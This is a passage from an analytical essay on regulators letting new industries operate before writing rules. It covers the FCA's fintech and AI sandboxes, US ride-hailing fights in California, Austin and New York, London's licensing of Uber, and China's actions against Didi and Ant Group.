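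Cornelli and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing firms that entered at different times. During 2017, for example, a firm from the November 2016 cohort can be compared with one that did not enter until July 2018. Both were good enough to be accepted, so the comparison removes much of the difference between strong and weak applicants. Firms that had entered raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than firms that had not yet entered, or about $700,000 at the average deal size. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 per cent. The gain was larger for young and small firms, and more of it came from foreign and first-time investors. This suggests the FCA's scrutiny reassured investors who knew little about a firm.

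Even this method cannot rule out every effect of timing, since a firm might apply just as its product was becoming attractive to investors, or delay raising money until it had been accepted. The researchers found no unusual pattern in fundraising before entry, but they warn that entry is not random. Selection is a bigger problem for their survival figures, which compare sandbox firms with outsiders. In early 2022 about 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating, against about 60 per cent of firms of similar age, location and industry, but the FCA had not judged the outsiders' products to be new and useful.

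Hellmann and colleagues separated the two explanations by measuring how sandbox firms differed from similar outsiders, which they called screening, and how the same firms changed after entering, which they called momentum. Sandbox firms had more staff than the outsiders and were more likely to raise money, but the researchers found no significant improvement after entry. They got the same result when they compared only sandbox firms that had entered at different times.

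| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main fundraising analysis | 56 | 38, all start-ups no more than seven years old at entry |
| Outsiders used for comparison | 158 similar financial technology firms, in a second analysis | 38 high-growth start-ups, each founded in the same industry and year as a sandbox firm |
| Main differences between firms held constant | All fixed characteristics of each firm | Industry, age and whether based in London |
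| Change after entry | About 15 per cent more capital | No significant change |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry. But they studied so few firms that their figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, a range that includes the 3.1-point rise found by Cornelli and colleagues. Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the way the other study let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive. They also drew their firms outside the sandbox from a database of companies already picked out as fast-growing, which is a demanding comparison. The sandbox may well have helped firms raise money for a year or two, but the evidence that it made them more likely to survive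 is weak.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more new companies started up in its line of business two to three quarters later, and more companies there raised money a year later. Competitors could have learned from the test what the regulator would accept. For instance, once the FCA had agreed that investors on one crowdfunding site could qualify by taking online tutorials and quizzes, other sites could expect to use the same method. But these increases were statistically significant in only a few of the quarters examined, and the sandbox might not have caused them, since a fashionable sector might attract both sandbox firms and other start-ups. If the spillovers are real, they matter more than the gains to participants, because they reach firms that the FCA never selected.

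### What regulators learned

Neither study measured what the FCA learned, although learning is the main reason for a regulator to wait. The best British example of such learning involves variable recurring payments, which let a customer approve a series of payments of different sizes in one go. The body that sets Britain's standards for sharing bank data tested these payments in the sandbox to see whether customers understood them. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, the body used the results to write consumer protection guidelines. It then developed technical standards, and an order from the competition regulator required the nine largest banking groups to make the changes. This case comes close to passing the test for regulatory learning, since evidence from a trial fed into requirements that banks had to follow. But the tester was a standards body, which could turn its findings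 into requirements far more easily than a start-up could.

The link between tests and rules is less direct for digital currencies. By 2019, 52 of the 135 products that the FCA had accepted used the kind of shared database on which cryptocurrencies run. The FCA learned from the tests how price swings and a shortage of exchanges could disrupt transfers. It also learned that banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of firms, which kept some tests from going ahead as planned. The FCA states that this work informed its guidance on which cryptoassets it regulates, but it does not name a test that changed the guidance. It has since tied tests to policy more directly. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, a report on its work in 2025, describes a group of firms testing stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a steady value) whose results are meant to inform policy before a new regime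 for cryptoassets begins.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In early 2019 CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, and the World Bank surveyed financial regulators for their *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019). Of the 24 regulators that answered a question about rule changes, 11 said they had changed rules as a result of their innovation schemes and 13 said they had not. Those schemes included advice desks and start-up programmes as well as sandboxes. Only 31 of the 62 regulators approached replied to the survey, and those with results to report may have been keener to respond.

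CGAP also checked such claims against public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes. Its *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports "little evidence" that the schemes had led to formal changes in regulation. It adds that learning may be less visible, for example when officials reinterpret an existing rule, or may take longer to appear. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* cites Malaysia, where the central bank adopted rules on checking customers' identities electronically, and concludes that sandbox tests can inform a change without prompting it.

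These findings suggest that sandboxes give officials early, detailed knowledge of products, and that this knowledge sometimes shapes a rule. But few regulators have published an account of how their observations led to changes. The FCA could make this easier to check by stating in each consultation paper which tests affected the proposal. Its plan to use more cohorts on a single theme should help, because officials can compare the evidence when ten firms test similar products.

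### Were customers protected?

The FCA reported in 2017 that all tests had kept to its standard safeguards. It gave no figures for complaints or losses, so the statement is about procedure more than results. Some customers clearly gained. In a trial by HSBC and a start-up called Pariti, people who used automatic savings rules saved about 20 per cent more than similar customers without them. Almost 70 per cent of the 23 regulators with sandboxes in CGAP's survey reported safeguards for customers. The others may not have answered the question, since CGAP's chart of those safeguards is based on 16 responses.

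Limiting the number of customers works best against harms that grow with that number, such as bad advice or lost transfers. Tests with few customers are less likely to reveal dangers that appear only when a business becomes large or after several years. A Chinese lending platform with a thousand customers would probably have passed a six-month test. Many of its loans would not yet have come due, new savers' money would have covered early withdrawals, and no rival's failure would have started a panic. A regulator relying on that test could have concluded that guaranteed returns were safe. It would have needed to examine the platform's capital and the length of its loans, as the FCA did with the firm that promised to sell homes, and to keep supervising the platform after the test.

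### The critics' case

One objection is that firms use acceptance as an official seal of approval. FF News reported in 2018 that some firms that had used the sandbox called acceptance a "badge of honour" and believed it raised their credibility with customers and investors. Cornelli and colleagues' results suggest that investors respond to it. That is useful if the FCA has checked what investors care about, but the FCA does not judge whether a business is likely to succeed, and it does not insure customers against losses. The savers on China's lending platforms showed how much a mistaken belief in official backing can cost. The FCA's defence is that its acceptance is worth something because it examines firms' plans and requires them to meet its normal licensing conditions.

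Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A case officer both advises a firm and monitors it, and the FCA counts investment in sandbox firms among its successes, reporting in 2019 that start-ups from the first cohort had raised over £135 million. An official whose project looks good when firms attract money has a reason to be lenient with them. The FCA can reply that its informal advice is not binding, so a firm relies on it at its own risk and the FCA can still take action against the firm. The suspicion is reasonable, but neither econometric study tests whether the FCA treats sandbox firms more gently after they leave.

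Sandboxes also reach few firms. On average, those in CGAP's survey had accepted 13 applications, while innovation hubs, which answer firms' questions about regulation, had accepted 170. The British sandbox has also become more selective. The FCA reported 14 acceptances against 142 applications in the year to March 2026, though some of those applications may still have been awaiting a decision. Accepted firms get a case officer to guide them, while rejected competitors must work out the rules alone or pay a consultant. Sandbox budgets ranged from $25,000 to more than $1 million, and the busiest sandboxes had the most staff. Running one is expensive for a small regulator, which might reach more firms with a hub.

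Supporters can answer that a trial need not include everyone, and that spillovers may benefit firms outside it. That answer depends on the regulator publishing what it learns. If the lessons stay in private conversations between case officers and firms, the sandbox mainly helps the firms admitted to it.

### AI sandboxes

Governments have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence, and financial regulators have moved furthest in some respects because they already had schemes to adapt. In 2025, 31 per cent of applications to the FCA's live sandbox and its advice service involved AI. Firms have tested generative AI in lending decisions and an app that gives financial advice without a human adviser. The FCA also opened a "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms experiment with shared data and AI tools at an early stage of development. The FCA received 132 applications for it in 2025 and accepted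 17 per cent.

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires each member country to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with others. A participating firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The 2024 Act set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for the sandboxes, but the EU's institutions have since negotiated a later one, along with other delays to the Act.

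In October 2025, Britain's government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let firms test AI products in sectors such as health care and transport while regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. This would go further than the usual FCA test, in which a firm has a limited licence but must still follow most of the rules.

In the United States, Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets a state office agree to relax rules for a company while it tests an AI product. One agreement allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew some prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. A similar Texas law, which took effect in January 2026, allows tests of up to 36 months. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. A product could gain millions of users in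 ten years, so the bill would protect against lock-in much less than a six-month test with a limit on customers.

These schemes are designed for applications of AI, such as credit checks, financial advice and prescriptions, not for frontier models themselves. The European law is the broadest, but its sandboxes are for AI systems, and it regulates general-purpose models under separate provisions. A start-up's product may run on a frontier company's model, but a sandbox agreement with the start-up covers only its own use of that model.

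## Ride-hailing in the United States and Britain

A firm in a sandbox needs the regulator's approval before it serves its first customer, but the American ride-hailing companies started without asking for approval. Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 with an app that summoned licensed limousine drivers. In 2012 Lyft and SideCar let people with no commercial licence carry passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon copied them with a cheaper service, UberX. Most large American cities limited the number of taxis and often set their fares, so the new services were illegal or close to it in many places. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) reports that investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion by early 2016. Governments that later tried to tighten the rules faced a rich company with millions of customers, though some still succeeded.

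### A new legal category in California

California leaves taxis to its cities and counties, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a state agency, regulates limousines and other prearranged cars. CPUC staff sent Uber, Lyft and SideCar cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations for operating without authority. In December 2012 the agency began writing rules for the companies, and during 2013 it signed settlements that let all three keep operating in the meantime. This was a fairly careful form of wait-and-see regulation, because the permission was in writing and the agency was already writing the rules that would replace it.

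The companies argued that the CPUC had no power over them. Uber claimed that it was not a carrier and that state law exempted internet-based services. SideCar called itself a technology platform for ridesharing. The California Highway Patrol disagreed, pointing out that a "donation" for a ride was payment for it. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected the companies' arguments and created a new category, the transportation network company, for any organisation that uses an app to connect paying passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles.

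Each company needed a state permit and had to check drivers' criminal and driving records, train them, inspect their cars on 19 points and carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident. The CPUC (2013) described the insurance requirement in a press release as stricter than the one for limousines. But the agency let the companies run the background checks themselves, and it did not limit the number of cars or control fares. Permit holders paid a third of one per cent of their Californian revenue in fees. San Francisco could still limit the number of taxis on its streets, but not the number of Uber drivers. The rules also did not settle whether the drivers were employees.

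Uber had welcomed the draft in July 2013 in a post titled *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward*. California was the first state to adopt such rules (The Next Web, *California becomes first state to regulate ride-sharing services*, 2013), and others followed. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter call the wider American pattern "disruptive regulation", in which a new company ignores the existing rules and lawmakers then write separate ones for it, while its older competitors remain under the original rules.

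### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Barry and Pollman, two American law professors, use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for companies that knowingly enter a business whose growth, or even legality, depends on changing the law, and that intend to change it. From the beginning, Uber's business depended on changing taxi law. Car makers, by contrast, have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency standards but were not founded to change them.

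The strategy usually begins in a legal grey area. A company can argue that lawmakers didn't have apps in mind when they wrote the taxi code, and keep operating until someone stops it. In Paris, Uber paid its drivers' fines after a new law made one of its services illegal.

Then the company grows as fast as it can, even at a loss. Uber normally kept about 20 per cent of each fare. In San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25 per cent but paid drivers as much as before. A ride that had cost $20 now cost $15, but the driver still received $16, so Uber lost a dollar. In return it gained another customer who would object if a politician tried to ban the service.

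Finally, the company asks those customers to lobby for it. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the agency to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and linked to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

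Barry and Pollman also explain where the strategy works best. It suits services that can add users cheaply, communicate with them often and appeal to rich and poor alike. It works better against city and state rules than national ones, since a company can start in the friendliest places and use them to press their neighbours. Uber opened in the suburbs around Portland, Oregon, before the city allowed it in. The strategy is less effective against judges, who are less swayed by petitions, and against laws under which executives can go to prison. In some states it is a crime to run a money-transfer business without a licence, and payment start-ups have been more cautious as a result.

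*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that these tactics create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. This argument has some merit, because taxi rules often protected the owners of scarce licences, and voters could judge ride-hailing better once they had used it. But a company that breaks the rules also chooses which issue reaches the public and pays for most of the advertising about it. The episodes in Austin and California show how much that advertising could achieve.

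### Austin's fingerprint rule

In December 2015 Austin's city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based background checks by February 2017. The city's taxi drivers already had to pass such checks. Uber and Lyft preferred checks based on names, which are quicker but easier for someone using a false identity to pass. A political committee backed by the companies collected enough signatures to put repeal of the ordinance to a public vote as Proposition 1. The companies spent more than $10 million on the campaign, according to *The Texas Hammer* (King 2017).

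On 7 May 2016, 56 per cent of voters rejected the repeal on a turnout of about 17 per cent, according to KUT News' *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). Uber and Lyft stopped serving Austin two days later.

Ride-hailing companies could still operate under the rule. According to the Texas Tribune, Uber continued to operate in Houston, which also required fingerprints, although Lyft had left. In Austin, smaller services that accepted the checks, including a non-profit called RideAustin, took over some of the trade. The companies more likely left because of the example Austin might set. An article in *Governing*, quoted by the Institute for Justice (2016), reported campaigns for fingerprinting in Atlanta, Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

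The companies won in the state legislature instead. The day after the vote, state senator Charles Schwertner called local rules "inconsistent and anti-competitive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber and Lyft halt service in Austin, Texas* (2016). A year later the Texas Senate passed House Bill 100 by a large majority (Pritchard, *State Senate trumps Austin's ride-hailing regulations*, 2017). The bill replaced city rules with a state permit, an annual fee and background checks without fingerprints. The governor signed it at the end of May 2017, and Uber and Lyft returned.

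Supporters of the bill had a reasonable case, since a driver in Texas may cross several city boundaries in a day and a single set of rules is simpler. Reason's *Uber On its Way Back to Austin* described the state's approach as a lighter hand replacing local overreach. But the legislature could have set a uniform rule that included fingerprints. Austin had adopted its rule, upheld it in a public vote and found smaller firms willing to obey it. It lost the rule only because the state intervened. Austin therefore meets the test for lock-in, since officials wanted a rule that they could no longer impose. The cause was political influence at state level, as support from the companies' customers in Austin had not been enough to defeat the rule.

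### Proposition 22

California's dispute was about whether drivers were employees, who have a right to the minimum wage, overtime and compensation for injuries at work. Assembly Bill 5, passed in 2019, turned a state supreme court decision into law and presumed that workers were employees. To treat someone as an independent contractor, a company had to prove three things: that the worker was free from its control, that the work lay outside its usual business, and that the worker had an independent trade in the same kind of work. JD Supra's *The Gig Continues* calls this the "ABC" test. The second condition was the hardest for Uber, because carrying passengers looks very much like its usual business.

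The companies continued to treat drivers as contractors after the law took effect in January 2020. The state sued, and in August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. They threatened to suspend service across California, and an appeal court put the order on hold. Meanwhile, the companies had written their own ballot measure, Proposition 22, for the November election. It declared app-based drivers to be contractors if the companies met certain conditions, and offered drivers some benefits in return. Gig companies spent $224 million on it, according to a CalMatters headline quoted in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*, and it passed with about 59 per cent of the vote.

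The main benefit is a guarantee of 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. If the minimum wage is $15, the guarantee is $18 an hour, so a driver who is busy for 36 minutes of an hour on the app is guaranteed $10.80, plus an allowance for mileage. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (2024), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, found that even with the guarantee, California's passenger drivers earned less before tips than drivers in the other cities it covered. California's delivery workers earned $3 an hour more than those elsewhere, including tips. Local differences in fares, traffic and the number of drivers could explain part of these gaps.

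Proposition 22 was also very hard to amend. DLA Piper's *California Proposition 22 upheld* (2024) notes that the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to change it. That is 70 of the 80 members of the Assembly and 35 of the 40 senators, so six senators can block any change. This design went against Collingridge's advice that governments prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

Drivers and a union challenged the measure in court, and a trial judge struck it down in 2021. An appeal court restored most of it in March 2023. The last question was whether voters could make law on workers' compensation, since the state constitution gives the legislature full power over that subject. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Castellanos v. State of California* that they could (opinion by Liu, 2024). The court left open whether other parts of the measure improperly restrict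 the legislature (Justia, *Castellanos v. State of California*, 2024).

The appeal court had removed one important clause, as the California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024) explains. The clause treated certain new laws, including any that let drivers bargain collectively, as amendments to Proposition 22, so they would need the seven-eighths majority. Without it, an ordinary majority could pass a law on drivers' unions.

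In 2025 California passed Assembly Bill 1340, which lets drivers form a union and bargain with all the companies at once while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft supported it as part of a deal in which, according to LexisNexis' *CA's New Rideshare Driver Unionization Law* (2025), the state significantly reduced the insurance they must carry for certain accidents. A union can win recognition with signatures from 30 per cent of active drivers. *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the state labour board certified the California Gig Workers Union on 9 September 2026, and that the union plans to survey drivers before it negotiates a first contract. Rideshare Drivers United, a rival group, warns in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) that it will take much more than bargaining to win real changes from companies that set pay by secret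 algorithms.

This is the clearest case of lock-in in American ride-hailing. The legislature passed a rule, the state tried to enforce it, and the companies replaced it with one they had written. Five years later the legislature recovered a little of what it had lost, in exchange for lowering insurance requirements.

The main argument against calling this lock-in is that the public wanted Proposition 22. *Fast Tracking Union Representation*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, reports that 87 per cent of drivers said they supported it in 2020. Many drivers value choosing their own hours. But the companies had spent months telling drivers and passengers that rejecting it would mean fewer jobs and higher fares, and they could carry out that threat. In 2013 the question would have affected only a few thousand drivers, and the companies could not have afforded such a campaign.

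### New York's cap and pay floor

New York City lost a regulatory fight with Uber in 2015 but won one in 2018. In August 2018 the city council froze new licences for most hired cars for one year, and the city later extended the freeze. The council also told the city's regulator, the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), to set minimum pay for drivers.

The TLC had a great deal of information because it licenses drivers, cars and the companies that dispatch them, and can require trip records as a condition of the licence. In January 2015 it suspended five of Uber's six bases in the city for refusing to hand over those records, and the company eventually complied. The agency then commissioned two economists to analyse the data and survey drivers. Their report, *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018), proposed a pay floor. According to The New School's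 *New Report Supports Minimum Pay for App-Based Drivers in New York City*, the economists found that 85 per cent of drivers earned less than the proposed minimum after expenses.

The pay formula initially set a minimum of 63.1 cents per mile plus 28.7 cents per minute of a trip, divided by the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers, which was 58 per cent. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore paid at least $23, compared with about $13 without the division. Dividing by this share compensates drivers for idle time. It also gives companies a reason not to put too many drivers on the road, because more idle time would raise the minimum pay for every trip.

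In *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*, Parrott, Reich and colleagues updated the estimates for the final rule, which took effect in February 2019. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) examined 500 million trips to measure its effects in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*. Drivers' pay rose by about 9 per cent in the first year. Passenger fares rose only slightly more than in Chicago, which had no pay floor, and waiting times fell. The companies absorbed part of the cost by taking a smaller share of each fare.

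The comparison with Chicago helps separate the rule's effect on fares from national trends. The estimate for pay is less certain because the licence freeze began only a few months earlier and could also have raised earnings. Two of the three researchers had designed the floor, so they had a stake in the result, although they used the regulator's records.

Companies also found that they could hold down the pay rate by locking drivers out of the app at quiet times, which made the remaining drivers look busier. The city later raised pay by 5 per cent, ended the automatic link between pay and drivers' busy time, and required 72 hours' notice of a lockout, with a $500 fine for locking out a driver within 16 hours of the first trip, according to WageIndicator's *What NYC's 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means*. This record passes the test for regulatory learning because officials collected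 data, wrote a rule based on it, saw how companies avoided the rule and changed it.

### London's licence refusals

London already had a licensing category that covered Uber. Under a 1998 law, any company that takes bookings for private hire cars in the city needs a licence from Transport for London (TfL), which must be satisfied that the company is "fit and proper". TfL licensed Uber in 2012 for five years. In September 2017 it refused to renew the licence, citing the company's failures in reporting serious crimes and its use of Greyball, software that could hide cars from officials. More than 800,000 people signed a petition in Uber's support.

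The petition did not change TfL's decision. Uber appealed to a magistrates' court, where it accepted that the refusal had been right and argued that it had since reformed. It had agreed, for example, to report serious crimes to the police itself. In June 2018 the court granted a 15-month licence with conditions.

TfL refused a longer licence in November 2019 after finding that unauthorised drivers could upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts, and had done so on at least 14,000 trips. Uber introduced checks on drivers' identities and won an 18-month licence on appeal in September 2020. It continued to operate throughout both appeals.

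London shows that regulators can still regulate a large ride-hailing company after five years of growth. When a licence expires, the company must show that it deserves another, whereas under a permanent permission the regulator must prove that something is wrong. Uber's appeals also went to a court, and Barry and Pollman expect a company's users to have less influence on judges than on legislators or government officials. Short licences had drawbacks, including years of litigation, and the court's decisions still depended on Uber's promises to improve.

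Britain settled the employment question through the courts. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a group of Uber drivers were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed that entitles them to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber's contracts described the drivers as independent businesses and Uber as their agent, but the court looked at who had control. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, and used passengers' ratings to remove those who scored badly. The court also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in to the app, in their licensed area and willing to accept trips.

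A month later Uber announced that its more than 70,000 British drivers would receive the minimum wage, holiday pay and pensions. But it counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, which is less than the court had recognised. Still, British drivers won by suing under existing law what Californian drivers had gained by statute and then lost. British companies cannot put their own bill to a public vote, and Parliament did not overrule the court.

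The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts show that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also limits the use of automated systems to manage workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Each country decides which facts trigger the presumption, so the directive's effect may vary a good deal across the union.

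New York and London each had an agency whose licence the companies needed, and no higher government took that power away. San Francisco never had that power, and Austin lost it. New York and London were also too valuable for the companies to abandon. Uber could leave Austin in protest, but New York was the largest market for hired cars in the United States.

### What the service did for passengers, traffic and safety

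People defended ride-hailing partly because it was worth a lot to them. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, measured the difference between what Uber passengers paid and the most they would have paid. Uber's surge pricing multiplies fares when demand is high. The software calculated the multiplier precisely but showed passengers a rounded figure, so a passenger saw 1.2 when the multiplier was 1.249 and 1.3 when it was 1.251, although conditions were almost identical. The researchers used these jumps, in data from almost 50 million sessions, to work out how many people gave up when the price rose.

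"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" (2016) estimated that UberX passengers in four American cities gained $2.9 billion in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. Two of the researchers worked for Uber, which supplied the data. The method measures passengers' immediate reactions to prices well, but it leaves out effects on everyone else, including taxi drivers and people stuck in traffic.

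Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, studied that traffic in San Francisco. They used a transport model to estimate road conditions in 2016 with the city's larger population and workforce but no ride-hailing, and compared this with measured speeds. Time lost to delays on weekdays rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, compared with 22 per cent in the model without ride-hailing, so delays were about a third longer than they would otherwise have been. The result depends on the model, and some of the researchers worked for the county's transport authority.

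Studies of ride-hailing's effect on road deaths conflict. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) compared road deaths before and after ride-hailing arrived in American cities, which it reached at different times. It found that deaths rose by about 3 per cent, possibly because drivers spend a lot of time on the road between passengers. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) found that total road deaths fell by 4 per cent and alcohol-related deaths by 6.1 per cent.

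The two studies used different data. Anderson and Davis had Uber's own monthly activity figures for each neighbourhood. They showed that when Uber entered a city explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in how much people used it. When they relied on entry dates, as most earlier researchers had, their results were inconsistent. Their finding is probably the more reliable, but other researchers need Uber's cooperation to check it.

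### Who held the data

California's regulator had planned to learn from the industry. Its 2013 decision required every company to report each year the date, time, postcode and price of every ride, the requests that drivers had refused, and accidents, complaints and drivers' hours. But footnote 42 let the companies file these reports confidentially, because the regulator wanted to protect new firms from competitors.

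Even the state had trouble getting all the data it had asked for, and it found Uber's Californian subsidiary in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 reporting rules. Cities had more trouble still. San Francisco demanded copies of Uber's reports for 2013 to 2017 and the data behind them, and the dispute reached the California Court of Appeal (2019). The ride-hailing figures in the San Francisco congestion study came from university researchers, who had recorded the car positions that the companies' apps showed to the public.

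In March 2020 the CPUC's *Decision on Data Confidentiality Issues Track 3* removed the footnote, which had been justified by competition in a young market. The agency said it now understood the industry better and that no competitor could rival Uber and Lyft, so publication could hardly put them at an unfair disadvantage. The companies continued to resist disclosure, and in 2021 the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) complained that the public had still seen nothing from the annual reports.

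The CPUC's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025) ordered the companies to publish most of their trip data for 2021 to 2024, with times rounded to the nearest half hour and drivers' names removed. The agency expected the data to help governments and academics judge ride-hailing's effects on traffic, safety and access. The decision also closed the proceeding the agency had opened in December 2012. By then New York had been using its trip records to set drivers' pay for more than six years.

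## China's ride-hailing and payment companies, 2016–2023

In China, tolerance of online platforms was national policy, whereas many American cities put up with ride-hailing because they could not stop it. In 2017 Premier Li Keqiang credited the success of Chinese technology companies to an "accommodating and prudent" approach to new industries. The government's annual reports from 2018 to 2020 repeated the phrase, which translators also render as "inclusive and prudent". In November 2020 the authorities halted the payment company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to start. Over the next two years they investigated, fined or restructured most of China's largest platform companies.

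### "Inclusive and prudent" supervision

In July 2019 China's State Council promised to keep regulating platforms on the principle that the state should let new kinds of business grow and should adapt its supervision to them. According to Xinhua's *China to nurture platform economy growth* (2019), a guideline that followed in August would cut red tape, ease market entry and lower compliance costs while keeping competition fair.

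In practice, companies could start first and seek approval later. *Agility Over Stability* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2022) shows that they did this before the slogan existed. Alibaba created Alipay, a service that held a buyer's payment until the goods arrived, although the law did not clearly allow it. The central bank wrote rules for such services in 2010 and licensed Alipay in 2011.

Regulators also left mergers alone. China restricted foreign investment in internet companies, so many of them sold foreigners shares in an offshore company tied to the Chinese business only by contracts. No agency wanted to review a merger involving this structure, because a review might seem to approve the structure itself. Alibaba and its rival Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority. When the retailer JD.com complained that Alibaba was forcing merchants to sell through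 only one platform, a practice known as "choose one from two", regulators relied on laws with low maximum fines, and companies paid the fines and continued the practice.

Companies also lobbied successfully. Lawmakers spent five years on an e-commerce law, passed in 2018, and dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties in the early drafts. Lobbying success like this usually points to lock-in, and an analyst said in 2014 that it would take "a seismic effort" to topple Alibaba. But events after 2020 showed that the companies were much weaker than they looked.

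Lizhi Liu, a scholar of Chinese e-commerce, calls the government's restraint "strategic nonregulation" in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*. Private platforms had taken on some government functions, which gave officials a reason not to regulate them.

### Didi, from legalisation to the app's return

Didi Chuxing and Uber carried passengers in China for years before any national rules covered them. In July 2016 seven ministries issued rules that made ride-hailing legal from November. An earlier draft had required companies to sign labour contracts with drivers, but the final version allowed other kinds of agreement. Cities could add their own conditions, and Beijing and Shanghai reserved the work for drivers with local household registration and locally registered cars. Didi kept growing, but when it later wanted to list its shares in Hong Kong, it could not show that it had the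 necessary licences in many provinces. This suggests that local governments had not enforced their rules strictly.

In 2018, drivers for Didi's carpooling service murdered two women who had booked rides. After a public outcry, Didi closed the service, and several big cities ordered the company to screen drivers better. The central government kept its accommodating policy.

Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021, although the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had reportedly urged it to carry out a thorough security review first. On 2 July the CAC announced a review of its own. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app on national security grounds, as the South China Morning Post reported.

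The CAC finished its investigation in July 2022 and fined Didi RMB 8.026 billion (US$1.2 billion). It also fined the chief executive and the president RMB 1 million each. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case* (2022), a translation of the decision, lists 16 violations going back to June 2015. Didi had collected 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The CAC also accused Didi of endangering national security but kept those findings secret.

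The CAC relied on three laws, none of which was in force when the violations began. The first took effect in 2017 and the other two in September and November 2021, after the investigation had started. The CAC addressed this by saying the violations had continued throughout. Even so, for most of the period no regulator had publicly told Didi that its data practices were illegal.

Didi gave up its New York listing. In January 2023, after a year and a half without new sign-ups, the company returned to app stores and began accepting new users again, according to DigiChina (2023), a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy.

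### Ant Group and the halted share sale

Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran Alipay and used it to sell loans, insurance and investments. Fortune (2020) reported that credit brought in nearly 40 per cent of Ant's revenue in the first half of 2020. Ant arranged small loans for hundreds of millions of people and businesses, but banks supplied almost 98 per cent of the money. The banks therefore bore nearly all of the loss when a borrower defaulted, and Ant had little reason to be careful about which loans it arranged.

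Regulators disagreed about Ant. The central bank would have to rescue any bank that got into trouble, and by 2018 it was drafting stricter capital rules for financial technology companies. The securities regulator wanted Ant to list on Shanghai's new technology exchange and hurried the application through. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing's Regulatory Crackdown Wipes $1.1 trln off Chinese Big Tech* puts the planned share sale at $37 billion, which would have been the largest in history.

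On 24 October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality, and mocked the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, as a club for the elderly. Senior officials were reportedly furious. On 31 October a government committee on financial stability decided that all similar financial businesses should follow the same rules. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published their draft 30 per cent rule for joint loans with banks, under which Ant would have to fund RMB 3,000 of the RMB 10,000 loan instead of RMB 200. The Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's share sale the next day.

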